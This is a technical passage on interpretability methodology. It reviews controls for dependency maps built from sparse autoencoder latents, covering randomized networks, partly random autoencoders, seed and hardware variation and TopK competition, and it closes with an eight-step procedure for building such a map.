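An untrained network has learned nothing, so any structure in a map of it must come from the data, the network's architecture or the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs for trained and randomized versions of the Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some randomized versions had random values in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Others had random weights everywhere except in the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. In another control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, which removed any consistent information about the words.

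For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 latents and then used the labels to distinguish correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the random-vector control scored near chance. The difference between trained and randomized versions was larger in small models.

The latents differed more in what they responded to. In the trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens than those in earlier layers. In the randomized models, most latents responded to only one token or a few, regardless of depth. The researchers claim that high label scores cannot show that SAEs find anything beyond what a random network contains, but they do not rule out that SAEs do.

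One reason that random networks produce understandable latents is that they preserve structure in their input. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and the columns of $D$ are their directions, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same features are active on the same inputs. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. The researchers left open which effect matters more in transformers.

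A co-activation map could therefore still contain modules after the network is randomized. Latents for the words "flour" and "oven" would still be active in the same recipes, so a map that counts co-activations over blocks of text could contain a recipe module.

Other tests separate trained and random networks more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in a model's own dimensions instead of SAE latents. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B scored 0.80, 0.76 and 0.84, while random versions scored 0.61, 0.60 and 0.68. None of the 175 features tested reached the 0.75 cutoff in the random Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 did in the random Mistral model. An open-ended search of the random models found only one candidate, whose tokens, including "widely" and "installed", had no common meaning. The result comes from one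 random version of each model, but it shows that the outcome of this control depends on what researchers measure.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Another control keeps the trained network but randomizes part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used three versions. One froze the decoder vectors at random values, and another froze the encoder at random values. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder vectors move during training but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

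The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The table compares the restricted SAEs with fully trained ones.

| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score for automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognizing a concept from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

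The last row matters most for dependency maps because it shows that successful interventions do not guarantee that a dictionary has found the model's features. However, the restricted SAEs are still partly learned, because the other half of each SAE is trained and a soft-frozen vector can gain a sizable learned part. For example, a vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in a new direction.

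Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK (which limits the total number of active latents in a batch of inputs), JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A map built from one of these SAEs would have no nodes for most of the features, and a regression could not control for them.

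### Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed

An SAE's initial weights depend on a random seed. If an SAE finds the model's features, changing the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs from different seeds, each with about 33,000 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximize average similarity, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

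Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

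This affects a map more than a list of latents, because an edge can have a counterpart in the other SAE only if both of its latents are shared. If the two latents were shared independently of each other, only about 18% of the edges in the Pythia map and 9% in the Llama map could have a counterpart. The true figures may be higher if connected latents tend to be shared together.

The team behind the Gemma Scope SAEs told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed. Agreement between maps of different Gemma Scope SAEs is therefore not evidence that the maps would be similar with a different seed.

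*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* studied this problem in more detail using 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. It called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder vector, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table shows how the shares of stable and unstable latents depend on the SAE design, with 16,384 latents in each SAE. The hierarchical TopK design trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active latents.

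| SAE design | Average number of active latents | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 90.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |

These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because the criterion is easier to meet, since it ignores the encoder and lets several latents match the same one. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but that share leveled off at about 8% for the main TopK design.

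A map restricted to stable latents would omit some rare features but keep most of what matters for prediction. Removing unstable latents changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity.

In the same experiment, unstable latents from different SAEs spanned similar subspaces. A simulation shows how this can happen. Of 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 80 had their own directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each SAE divided the plane along different directions. If this also happens in language models, different SAEs could recover the same module without recovering the same individual latents.

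The evidence for such modules is still limited. The unstable latents in GPT-2 span the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions, which is a large region rather than a set of small, distinct planes. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) offers some support for comparing whole SAEs. It studied summary properties of SAEs instead of single latents and found nearly identical results with three random starts.

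Retraining SAEs with a different seed also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that the share of latents that recurred across seeds collapsed when the SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, although the latents' labels could still score well. Repeatable latents are therefore better evidence of learned structure than convincing labels. The result does not yet show the same for repeatable edges, because nobody knows whether groups of latents would also become unstable in the random network.

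### Edges created by a fixed number of active latents

A TopK SAE makes its latents compete, because exactly $k$ can be active at once. If $F$ latents are otherwise unrelated and equally common, two of them are active together with probability

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{F(F-1)}$$

The Geneformer SAEs have $k = 32$ and $F = 4{,}608$, so this is only 3% below the rate for independent latents. Competition has a larger effect when some inputs need many latents of one kind.

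Suppose a topic is present in half of all inputs, and its latents take 16 of the 32 places for active latents on those inputs. The remaining latents share the other 16 places when the topic is present and all 32 when it is absent. Two unrelated latents outside the topic are then active together 11% more often than if they were independent, because both are less likely to be active when the topic is present. A latent inside the topic and one outside it are active together a third less often than if they were independent. The map could therefore contain two opposing groups even if the topic had no effect on the other features in the model.

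Shuffling each latent separately cannot reveal the edges created by competition between latents, just as it cannot reveal indirect edges. Researchers could instead rebuild the map from the encoder's values before the SAE selects the largest ones, or with a JumpReLU SAE. An edge that disappears in both cases probably came from the limit on active latents.

### Variation between training runs and hardware

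In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much a map changes when researchers train the language model itself again. They connected latents in layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B to latents in layer 22, scored each pair by the average product of their activations over 500 prompts, and kept the 10,000 strongest edges. They then trained the model further on examples of software function calls and rebuilt the graph.

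The distance between two graphs here is one minus the Jaccard similarity of their edges, so identical graphs have a distance of 0. The further training moved the graph by 0.057 to 0.061, while models given the same further training with different seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. Every trained model was farther from the original than from any other trained model, so the training had an effect beyond the variation between seeds, which a study that trained only one model could not have shown.

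Chen and colleagues also found that rebuilding a graph on a different type of GPU could change it about as much as changing the seed, so they built all the graphs in each comparison on one type of GPU. Small numerical differences can change which edges rank in the top 10,000, so a fixed cutoff makes a map look less stable than the underlying scores are.

Their controls ruled out two other apparent findings. In the original model, 1% of the active latents in layer 22 already received 42.7% of the total edge weight, so a similar concentration in the further-trained models is not evidence that further training caused it. An apparent relation between model size and this concentration disappeared once they controlled for dictionary size.

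### A full procedure for a dependency map

Each of these controls addresses a different error, so a convincing map needs several of them. The procedure below draws on the methods and problems described so far. No published study appears to have applied all of it to one map. Chen and colleagues come closest. They used repeated training runs, a random graph with matching degrees, a random dictionary, a control for dictionary size and a causal test planned in advance, but they used these to compare versions of a model and did not look for modules.

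1. Build a separate graph for each kind of edge. If co-activation and ablation effects share a graph, latents that merely occur in the same topic can look like a group with a common function.

2. Set aside dense latents, such as those active on more than 10% of tokens, and study them separately. Otherwise they can become hubs, or false parents of almost every rare latent. They should not be treated as noise, because *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* identifies some that represent a token's position and others that are active on nearly every token for a reason internal to the model. A regression for conditional dependence should still control for them.

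3. Use linear probes to check for absorption, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters, and record a possible parent-child link wherever a specific latent has taken over a general one's direction. Without this step, the map may show a parent and its child as mutually exclusive.

4. Compare the map and its groups with shuffled data that preserves document and position. For a map that counts single tokens, researchers could limit the shuffle within each document to blocks of 16 neighboring tokens, which also preserves each latent's approximate position. Edges that are just as strong after shuffling come from topic or position.

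5. Repeat the map with SAEs that differ in seed, dictionary size and the way they limit active latents. This guards against mapping the peculiarities of one SAE. Because individual latents often fail to reappear, researchers should also compare modules by the tokens on which they are active and the subspaces they span.

6. Repeat it on another corpus, and include only latents that are active often enough in both. This guards against mistaking the organization of one collection of text for that of the model, since *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* found some structure in only one of its two corpora. A map made from the words alone would show which modules need no model to explain them.

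7. Randomize the network's weights, train a new SAE on its activations and build the map again. Modules that also appear in this map do not depend on what the network learned. One random network gives little statistical certainty. If training made no difference, the trained network would still have a 1 in $k + 1$ chance of scoring higher than all of $k$ random ones, so reaching the usual 5% level takes 19 random networks. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, which suggests a cost of roughly 230 GPU hours for one layer of a model like Gemma 2 2B.

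8. Predict the effects of ablating each module before measuring them, including which outputs should stay the same. Then compare the results with those for random groups of latents of the same size and activity. This guards against finding an explanation for whatever happens, and against treating any large effect as proof of a module.

Chen and colleagues' causal test shows why the predictions need to be specific. Using 4,816 new prompts, they ablated latents whose edges had changed during the further training. At the setting with 10,000 edges, the average effect was 12 times that of ablating matched random latents, and the median was 3.5 times. But they had also predicted how the effects would differ between stages of training. At two of the three settings, the difference went the opposite way, and at the third, the graph failed a check on whether it represented the model faithfully. They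 therefore claimed that training had changed the structure of the graph, but not that it had changed the model's mechanism.
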